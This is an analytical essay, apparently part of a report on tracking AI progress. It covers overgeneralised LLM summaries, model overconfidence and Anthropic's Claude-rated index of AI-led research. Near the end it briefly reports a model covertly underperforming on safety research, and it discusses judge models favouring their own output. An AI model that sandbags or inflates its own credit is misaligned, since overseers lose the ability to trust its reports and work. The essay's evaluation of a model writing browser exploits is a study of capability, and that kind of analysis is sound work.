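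A second comparison could follow the salary experiment by presenting the same figures under two labels, once as the results of an AI system and once as those of conventional software. The right answer might also differ between the labels, since AI may improve faster than conventional software. Researchers would therefore need the true results for both kinds of system, just as Trabelsi and colleagues needed real salaries to tell a justified premium from an exaggerated one.

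## Summaries that lose the limits of a finding

A tracker can read the right page and still mislead people if its summary leaves out the conditions under which a result holds. It may generalize a result from one setting, so that "the model beat doctors on 50 written cases" becomes "the model beats doctors". It may present a past result as current, so that "was the best system in March" becomes "is the best system". It may also turn a company's statement into a fact by dropping the words "the developer reports". Omitting the setting or the company's name usually makes AI look better than the evidence supports, which is one way a tracker ends up repeating hype. Presenting an old result as current often makes AI look less advanced than it is.

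### Broader claims in summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from medical journals. The other 600 covered 100 full medical articles.

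The researchers coded a text as "generalised" if it stated its results in the present tense, as a recommendation, or about a whole category with no quantifier ("parental warmth is protective"). In one example, an abstract reported that two doses of a diabetes drug had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug effective and safe for such patients and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. The researchers judged summaries against the original texts, so they didn't test whether the broader claims were true.

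The table shows how many of the medical abstracts and the models' summaries of them contained a generalised conclusion. Some models received only the plain request.

| Text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | |
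| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | 51% | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model that received the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, it raised the odds of such a conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Setting the randomness of the output to zero lowered the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

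Experts had already summarised the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, so the models' summaries of those articles could be compared with human ones. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70) in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The gap might have been smaller if the comparison had been with university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate.

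The paper's own abstract leaves out a limit when it describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. The figure behind this, 4.85, is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a third of the experts' summaries were generalised, 4.85 times the odds would mean 71% for the models, only about twice as many. For Llama 3.3 the study gives an odds ratio of 39, but the percentages, 89% and 20%, differ by a factor of only about four and a half.

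The abstract also states that three of the models overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, but doesn't mention that all those cases were medical. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 original abstracts were already generalised. When given a plain request, the four older models each produced between 83 and 91 generalised summaries of them. By this measure, they broadened medical abstracts but left the others much as they were. The newer models summarised only medical texts.

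Much of the effect may also come from changes of tense. In all eight counts that Peters and Chin-Yee published for the older models, the number of summaries that introduced a generalised conclusion equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present. That change is often harmless in medicine, since a drug that worked last year probably still works. It matters more for AI, where the best system in March may rank third by June. But AI papers often already report their results in the present tense, so this measure would probably detect few problems in summaries of them, even if the summaries dropped important conditions.

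Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse and that Claude was the most faithful, but the evidence for both claims is mixed. On a plain request for a summary, ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts (p = 0.064), but they contained twice as many generalised conclusions, and each version of Claude wrote broader summaries than the last. One possible cause of overgeneralisation is training on human ratings, which may reward confident answers over careful ones.

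All ten models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns other tasks. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study in which AI tools changed the meaning of text when asked only to correct its grammar, and a benchmark on which three models missed more than 60% of the relevant papers on a topic. Neither result shows how often current models broaden a claim, but a tracker that misses most of the literature will also miss many of the papers that qualify a finding.

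### Old news in the present tense

AI assistants that answer news questions resemble trackers more closely, because they find sources as well as summarise them. In May and June 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was sources that were missing or didn't support the claim (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30 to 37% for the others.

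Several of the errors presented outdated information as current. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Asked about bird flu, it said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, relying on a BBC article from 2006. A language model tracking AI progress could easily make the same mistake with an old test score, and a reader who sees only the summary would have no way to notice.

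The journalists rated no human-written answers, so the 45% can't be used to compare assistants with people. The journalists also work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers. The assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, even though the second round used free versions and the first mostly used paid ones. The share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. If that trend has continued, assistants may now be less likely to present a company's opinion of its own product as a fact.

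### An AI example: 72% and 4.4%

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describing the model's tests. One test measured how often the model could write a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for the Firefox 147 browser. The model made 250 attempts, starting from crashes that an earlier Claude model had found. The test left out some of the browser's main defences.

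Mythos Preview succeeded fully in 72.4% of attempts, which matches Anthropic's separate statement that it produced 181 working exploits. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, so Anthropic repeated the test without them. The new figures are in a chart, which *Firefox 147*, a web page about the test, transcribes along with the original results:

| Model | Full success, all bugs | Full or partial, all bugs | Full success, two bugs removed | Full or partial, two bugs removed |
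|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

A one-line summary would probably keep the most striking number, as in "Claude can hack Firefox 72% of the time." This doesn't mention the missing defences, the list of known crashes or the dependence on two bugs. It also suggests that the model could exploit 72% of the bugs, whereas Anthropic found that the model used four distinct bugs in all.

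"The real success rate was only 4.4%" is no better as a summary. An attacker needs only one way into a browser, so recognising the easiest bugs and exploiting them reliably is a real ability, which the 72% measures. The 4.4% is better evidence of how well the model handles harder bugs. Even there, the model succeeded more often than the two earlier models, and its rate of full or partial success hardly changed.

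Describing the two bugs as "already fixed" can also mislead, because a reader might wrongly conclude that the remaining 4.4% were attacks on flaws that were still open. Firefox 148 had fixed all the bugs in the test. The two bugs differed from the others in how easy they were to exploit.

One sentence can include most of these conditions: "In Anthropic's April 2026 test on an outdated Firefox without its main defences, Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits in 72% of attempts, but in 4% once the two easiest bugs were removed." This is about four times as long as the headline version. A tracker with a strict word limit will have to leave out some conditions, but the dependence on two bugs changes the result most, so it should be among the last dropped.

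### Caution can mislead too

People may also keep repeating the 4.4% figure after it is out of date. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts on the full test, and by September it had reported 98.0% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Neither account includes a run without the two bugs, so the newer models may just be exploiting the same two more reliably. But quoting 4.4% as what AI can do now would be a guess based on an older model.

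The September document also reports a different test, which used 41 recent bugs in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with several defences switched on. Mythos 5.1 succeeded fully in 222 of 410 runs. Each bug had ten runs, so the successes must be spread over at least 23 of the 41 bugs, and two easy bugs can't explain them. A summary that cited the old 4.4% against this result would make solid evidence look doubtful.

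Stock caveats can have the same effect. "Test results may not reflect real-world use" applies to almost every AI result, so it doesn't help a reader tell a strong result from a weak one. A caveat like "Almost every success relied on two bugs" is more useful because it applies to one result and suggests a way to check it. Stock caveats can also mislead. Language models do make mistakes in mathematics, but that warning would be wrong in a summary of the Navier–Stokes proof, because a computer had verified every step.

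Models sometimes understate findings. Peters and Chin-Yee counted summaries that were narrower than the original as well as those that were broader. With a plain request, Claude 2 narrowed 13 of 200 abstracts and broadened 10, while ChatGPT-4o narrowed 3 of 100 and broadened 48, so narrowing was much rarer than broadening in some models. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes earlier work on medical evidence in which models overstated some results and made others ambiguous.

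In a more extreme case from the EBU study, a journalist asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested the journalist might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Language models could dismiss a surprising AI result in the same way, as Gemini did when it treated real new models as speculative.

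### When the evidence itself is weak

Even a summary that keeps every limit can be no stronger than its source. Costa's audit of the public evidence on AI progress, which ends on 12 August 2026, examines the sources themselves. It treats a test score as

*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*

where *θ* is the system's ability, *p* the instructions and tools it had, *r* its computing budget, *j* the method of scoring and *ε* random error. The function *h* depends on the test and its version. A score can therefore rise while ability stays the same, and a summary that gives only the score hides the reason.

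Costa broke the record into 144 dated events: 62 releases of AI systems, 62 test results and 20 others, such as corrections, changes to tests and field experiments. Each quantitative result has a named source and a grade for the quality of its evidence. Costa then checked whether the measurements could be combined, whether successive versions of a test were comparable and how much the results relied on the same sources.

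The share that falls short depends on the standard. If each system needs both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, 89% of the systems fall short. Of the quantitative results, 73% (52 of 71) fall short if relying on METR's programme counts as a weakness, and 92% do if they must have appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. These percentages describe a sample that Costa selected, not all evidence about AI, and the lack of peer review is a poor guide to quality in a field where journals are slow.

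A tracker could also misreport the audit by saying that three-quarters of the evidence comes from AI companies. The audit classes 76% of the 71 results as "laboratory releases", but that class includes results from METR, an independent non-profit. METR produced 52 of the results and only 17 fall outside the class, so at least 35 of METR's must be inside it. METR's 52 results also cover only 26 systems, each measured at two success rates, so they contain less information than 52 independent results would.

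Comparisons between versions of a test are another weakness. Six systems in the sample had taken both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Costa fitted a line relating the two sets of scores. A slope of 1 would mean that the new test shifts every score by the same amount, and a slope of 2 that it doubles the gaps between systems. The slope was 0.98 when the scores were expressed as log-odds, 1.31 as plain percentages and 1.98 as logarithms. A tracker could report any one of these slopes accurately, but each gives a different impression of how the tests compare. The data are also too thin for more careful wording to solve the problem. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 on the log-odds scale would take about 23 systems tested on both versions.

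## Predicting their own success

When there are few published measurements, someone following AI could ask a language model what it can do. The answer is somewhat useful because models often estimate a higher chance of success on tasks they complete than on tasks they fail, but these estimates tend to be too high.

### Estimates before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested Llama, GPT and Claude models in three settings. In the first, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks in a single attempt, and separately attempted them all. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning, because a reasoning model could solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Overconfidence generally did not fall as models became more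 capable, except in the Claude family, where each more capable model was less overconfident.

In the second setting, a model received offers for nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for a wrong one. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average. It saw the results of the contracts it accepted. Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%.

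The third setting used 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. A model could run up to 70 commands on each problem, and after every command it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as a model got to know the problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on problems they went on to solve, but they also gained it, more slowly, on the others. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

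Confidence doesn't always rise during a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a separate copy of the model reviewed the unfinished work on 100 harder software problems. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, while the true success rate was 27%. The estimate fell somewhat more for successful attempts (46 points) than for failures (38 points), so falling confidence didn't predict failure. The results may differ from the earlier study's because a second copy did the judging, but the models and problems also differed.

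### Reasonable choices based on bad estimates

The contracts also tested whether models act on their estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for a stated chance of success above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The models were cautious, requiring a stated chance above 50% when 50% was enough to break even. Their choices were therefore roughly rational given their estimates, and their mistakes came from errors in those estimates.

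The study's second test of rationality adds little to this. It asked whether the choices fit a utility function *u* that rises with profit *w*. At the cut-off *p*, accepting and declining are equally attractive, which gives

*p*[*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*)] = (1 − *p*)[*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)]

For any *p* between 0 and 1, if one step of profit adds utility, the next does too, so the function was bound to rise. The evidence for rationality comes from how consistently the models kept to their cut-offs.

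Suppose a model believes it has an 80% chance of completing a task, but the true chance is 50%. With a reward of $1 and a penalty of $1, it expects to gain

0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60

and accepts. The true average gain is 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = $0, so over 100 such tasks it expects $60 and makes about nothing. If the penalty is $2, the model still expects to gain $0.40 per task, but it loses $0.50 on average. In general, accepting pays when the chance of success exceeds

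penalty / (reward + penalty)

With a $1 reward, the model will accept any task whose penalty is below $4, although it should decline whenever the penalty is above $1. Its overconfidence therefore costs it money only when the penalty is between $1 and $4. At a $5 penalty, it correctly declines even though it overestimates its chance of success.

A model can also compensate for overconfidence by becoming more cautious. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of those it was offered, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made roughly no profit.

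### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration concerns whether the percentages are right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher percentages to successes than to failures. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

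If a model estimates its chances of completing four tasks at 95%, 90%, 80% and 75% and completes only the first two, its AUROC is 1. It is still badly overconfident, because its estimates averaged 85% and it completed only half the tasks. Subtracting 35 percentage points from every estimate would correct the average without changing the ranking. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested discriminated better than chance, despite being overconfident throughout.

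*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's predictions of its own success in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. On 12 August 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model then worked on the problems until 1 September.

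| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. Its estimates still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the problems it had rated highest.

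The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.91, and the true uncertainty is larger because some of the solved problems were closely linked. The model's overconfidence is much more certain. Selecting problems by the model's estimates doesn't explain it, because a calibrated model's estimates would match its success rate even on problems it rated highly. But the list can't show whether the model underestimates its chances on problems it rated below 50%.

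### Other models of 2026

Overconfidence seems to be worse where a model is weaker. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a strong open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on an easier set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points on the easier set and by 24 and 41 on the harder one. All three lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but not by enough. This is a problem for people following AI progress, who mostly want to know about tasks at the edge of what models can do.

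Models are also overconfident about answers they have already given. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images, were overconfident. Even Claude Sonnet 5's confidence was 10.1 points too high.

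In early experiments for *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models to rebuild existing programs and then estimate their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work. But Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. For the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the study reports predictions of how long a task would take, but not of how well it would go.

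Overconfidence fell by up to 15 points when Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing copies to look for bugs before giving an estimate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad programs about equally. A simple statistical correction, fitted to past results, calibrated that model far better but couldn't improve its AUROC of 0.58. The corrected estimates would be accurate on average but of little use for judging any particular program.

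### Comparisons with people

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study led by Trent Cash at Carnegie Mellon University. People and four chatbots, using models that are now old, estimated their scores before and after tasks such as trivia and recognising sketches. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates, while the chatbots, if anything, raised theirs. Gemini expected to recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised more than 14.

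Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, used newly generated reasoning questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Five models overestimated their accuracy, by between 20 points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 points (GPT-3.5). People expected to get 70% right and got 66%. When completely certain, people were right 81% of the time, no better than GPT-4o. But they were better at recognising doubt. Answers they gave a 50% chance of being right were right 54% of the time, whereas when GPT-4o's confidence fell by 10 points, its accuracy fell by about 25.

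The same study found that people who saw a model's answer became about 6 to 7 points more accurate. But their confidence rose even more, and their overconfidence at least doubled.

### Training models to judge themselves

Developers can train a model to recognise its limits, but the training may damage the abilities the model is learning to judge. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger model. To determine the right decision for each problem, they had each model try it five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three did.

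The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, taught the models to reproduce these labels. On average, they kept 33.7% of their original accuracy in mathematics and 19.9% in science. The smaller OLMo2 model kept 2.1% in mathematics. This loss of accuracy also made their self-assessments less reliable, because the labels described what the models could do before training. In one case, a model matched the old labels increasingly well while its judgment of its current ability got worse.

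Reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for choosing correctly, preserved about 100% of the original accuracy and usually produced the best decisions. However, fine-tuning does not always cause heavy losses in accuracy. Qwen3-4B kept all its mathematical ability when its fine-tuning included ordinary problem-solving. Its decisions scored 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 after reinforcement learning.

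Another version of Qwen3-4B, trained on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. The close match overstates its self-knowledge, because only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were right. Attempting every problem would have been the right decision 81.8% of the time.

Even a correct decision to attempt a problem doesn't imply a high chance of success. A model that solves a mathematics problem 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and one success is enough for the problem to be labeled "solvable". The study also trained only small models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, which it tested without training, chose to attempt more problems than they solved.

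### Overrating itself, underrating the field

A model can overrate its own chances of success and still underrate AI progress. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were overconfident about programming tasks in Barkan and colleagues' study, yet in the CUSP study they typically predicted that scientific advances would come later than they did. For the reasons given earlier, though, CUSP is weak evidence that the models really expect advances too late.

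A model's estimate of its own success concerns one system attempting one task now. It is based mainly on the task description and how promising a plan looks. Khaitan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra repeatedly mistook a plausible way to simplify a problem for a full proof. An estimate for the field concerns the best result that any system will achieve, including systems that don't exist yet, with many attempts and perhaps much more money. It is based mostly on what the model has read about AI, which may be old. Predicting the results of experiments, where the code already exists, and rating finished work by similar models, as in Anthropic's index, are different tasks from both.

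Suppose the true chance that one system solves a problem is 10%, and 20 equally good systems try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A model that puts its own chance at 60% and the field's at 70% greatly overestimates its own and underestimates the field's.

Whether a model seems overconfident can also depend on how many attempts it gets. On the easier tasks in *Blind Spots*, the small model Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success at about 80% on average. It succeeded in 42% of single attempts, but solved 85% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. Its estimate was therefore much too high for a single attempt, but slightly too low for 32.

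The chance that any AI system completes a task by the end of the year can't be lower than the chance that one particular model completes the same task today. A model that estimates 60% for itself and 40% for any system has made a mistake, so asking for both estimates is a useful check.

Neither a model's estimate of its own success nor its forecast for the field can replace a measured success rate. On one task in *Blind Spots*, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Agreement between models can't replace measurement either. Three leading models predicted success or failure on Kaddour and colleagues' software problems before work began. They made the same prediction for 87% of the problems, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A forecast for the field rests partly on older measurements,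 so treating it as new evidence of current ability counts those measurements twice.

Measured results can correct a model's estimates only if they come from the same model and similar tasks. Taking 20 points off Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of its own programs would have removed most of the average error. The same correction would have left Claude Opus 5's ratings typically more than 30 points too low.

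## Anthropic's index of AI-led research, rated by Claude

In Anthropic's index, Claude rates how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) Claude itself leads. Measured results can correct a model's estimates of its own success, but outsiders have little evidence to check these ratings against.

Little else could replace the index. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". One concern about the index is that Claude may favour Claude, but the difficulty of deciding whether an AI system led a piece of work or only helped may be a bigger problem.

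### From 15,000 tasks to one percentage

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them in a tree of 542 nodes, and the 378 narrowest categories cover about 40 tasks each on average. Claude then investigated how the work was done and how much of it AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned a level of automation.

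The levels come from a scale that Epoch AI proposed, which resembles the one for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates". At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AL5 (fully autonomous) | 0% |
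| AL4 (AI leads) | 26% |
| AL3 (AI collaborates) | more than about 64% |
| AL2 and below | less than 10% |

The AL3 figure follows from Anthropic's statement that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

IT之家 describes the 26% as a share of the company's R&D work but gives no weights for the categories. If all 378 categories counted equally, Claude would lead about 98 of them. Other weights could give a very different figure. For example, if a team has ten kinds of task and Claude leads three that together take up 5% of the staff's time, Claude leads 30% of the work by category but 5% by time. Weighting by staff time also makes a task count less as Claude takes over more of it, because the task then needs less staff time.

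In the published steps, Claude investigates and a Claude rater then assigns the level, with no human ratings for comparison. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a post on a Korean programmers' forum, 박정환 (2026) reports that outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements at a workshop. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether the rater gave any particular task the right level. According to the post, outsiders would need a common method to verify the index, and a third party or another company's model would need to check the rater. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor the figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

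### How the threshold and the rater could move the 26%

The same ratings give 0%, 26% or over 90%, depending on whether the index counts work at AL5, at AL4 and above, or at AL3 and above. The border between AL3 and AL4 matters most for the published figure, because about two-thirds of the work is rated AL3. Suppose a researcher chooses a question, Claude designs and runs the experiments, and the researcher rejects Claude's first analysis and suggests another. Raters could reasonably disagree about whether that is supervision or collaboration.

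If a more generous rater moved a tenth of the AL3 work up a level, the index would rise to about 32%. If a stricter one moved a tenth of the AL4 work down, it would fall only to about 23%. This asymmetry means that even a rater with no bias in either direction would tend to make the index too high. Let *A* be the true share of work at AL4, *C* the true share at AL3, and *e* the chance that the rater confuses the two. The reported share is then

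(1 − *e*)*A* + *eC*

If *A* and *C* add up to 90% and the rater errs 10% of the time, a reported 26% corresponds to a true share of about 21%.

The index was under 1% in February. If the rater had mistaken a tenth of all other work for AI-led work, it would have reported about 10%. The low figure is fairly good evidence against a crude bias towards Claude, provided that the same model rated both months with the same instructions. It is weaker evidence about August, because much of the February work may have been far below the threshold for counting as AI-led, where mistakes are unlikely, while most of the August work was close to it.

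The choice of tasks could also affect the trend. The sample comes from July, so if Anthropic applied the same list to February, it left out any work that staff did then and have since dropped. A fresh sample each month could show Claude's share rising even if Claude took over no existing work, because AI can also add tasks. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that they used Claude for work they had previously neglected. If people do 100 tasks and Claude then takes on 35 new ones that nobody had time for, Claude leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although people still do all of the original 100.

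These uncertainties affect any extrapolation of the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating all of it by the end of the year. The two published points are too few to determine the date. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in about February 2027. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through the same points reaches 50% in October 2026.

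### What researchers know about self-preference

The idea that models favour their own text comes from the first large tests of language models as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared models' verdicts on pairs of answers with people's. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and an early version of Claude favoured its own answers by about 25%. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a bias.

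In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng investigated why models favour their own text. They trained models to become better or worse at recognising their own summaries of news articles, and the models that recognised their own text more reliably also favoured it more strongly. Familiarity is another proposed explanation. According to tianpan.co's *Judge Model Independence* (2026), models give higher marks to text they find predictable, whether or not it is correct, and this includes text from models with similar training.

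A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If it writes the better answer in 70% of pairs and prefers its own in 75%, its bias is about five percentage points, even though it chooses its own answer three times as often as the other. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated bias from justified preference by using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check which answer was correct. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were better. The bias appeared mainly when the judge's own answer was wrong, and in those cases stronger models were more biased. More recently, Bansal and colleagues found no self-preference when models forecast the results of experiments.

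### Who did the work, and how good it was

These experiments tested how models judge quality, whereas Claude's ratings for the index describe who did the work. The Claude rater doesn't choose between Claude's text and someone else's, and a rating of AL4 doesn't mean the work was good, since Claude can lead a project that goes badly. The finding that early models favoured their own answers by 10% or 25% therefore doesn't transfer directly, and it would be a mistake to subtract those amounts from the index.

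Self-preference could still bias the ratings indirectly. The rater relies on an investigation that Claude wrote, and Claude probably wrote some of the underlying records too. If an agent's log details the agent's work but mentions a researcher's key suggestion in half a line, a rater that finds such logs natural and convincing may overlook the suggestion. Deciding who led a project also requires some judgment of quality. If a researcher contributes one idea and Claude runs 40 hours of experiments, the answer depends on how much the idea mattered.

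Using separate Claude models to investigate and to rate catches some careless mistakes, but the two may share blind spots. Research cited on tianpan.co covered 18 models from six families and found that models of the same family behaved alike to a significant degree. The rater also cannot take into account a decision that the investigator missed, such as one that two people made over lunch.

Other tendencies could make the index too low. Models' ideas about themselves are often outdated. They usually overestimate their chances of success, but Claude Opus 5 tended to underrate its own programs. A model also may not make an honest effort on this kind of work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research.

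Researchers could measure how much the name matters by replacing "Claude" and "the researcher" with "A" and "B" in the same project records, asking the rater how far A led the work, and comparing the new ratings with the original ones. The writing style might still identify Claude, so having another model rewrite the records first would help. Raters from other companies would provide a second test, though they could share a general tendency to credit AI. Both tests show only whether the ratings agree. To check whether the ratings are right, researchers would have to ask the people who worked on a random sample of the projects, who have biases of their own.

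### METR's outside assessment

METR instead measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the 11-week investigation, which took place between August and October 2026. A small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, figures on computing power and staffing, and test scores for released and unreleased models. The team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

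METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8) on well-specified tasks. According to Globaia, the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the test scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is wider than the interval, so a tracker that reported only "1.9 (1.5 to 2.8)" would understate the uncertainty.

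The choice of models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz points out that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that the results for released models alone could be explained by one jump with no lasting change of pace. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its competitors. It could also result from uneven data, if METR had scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but not for other companies'.

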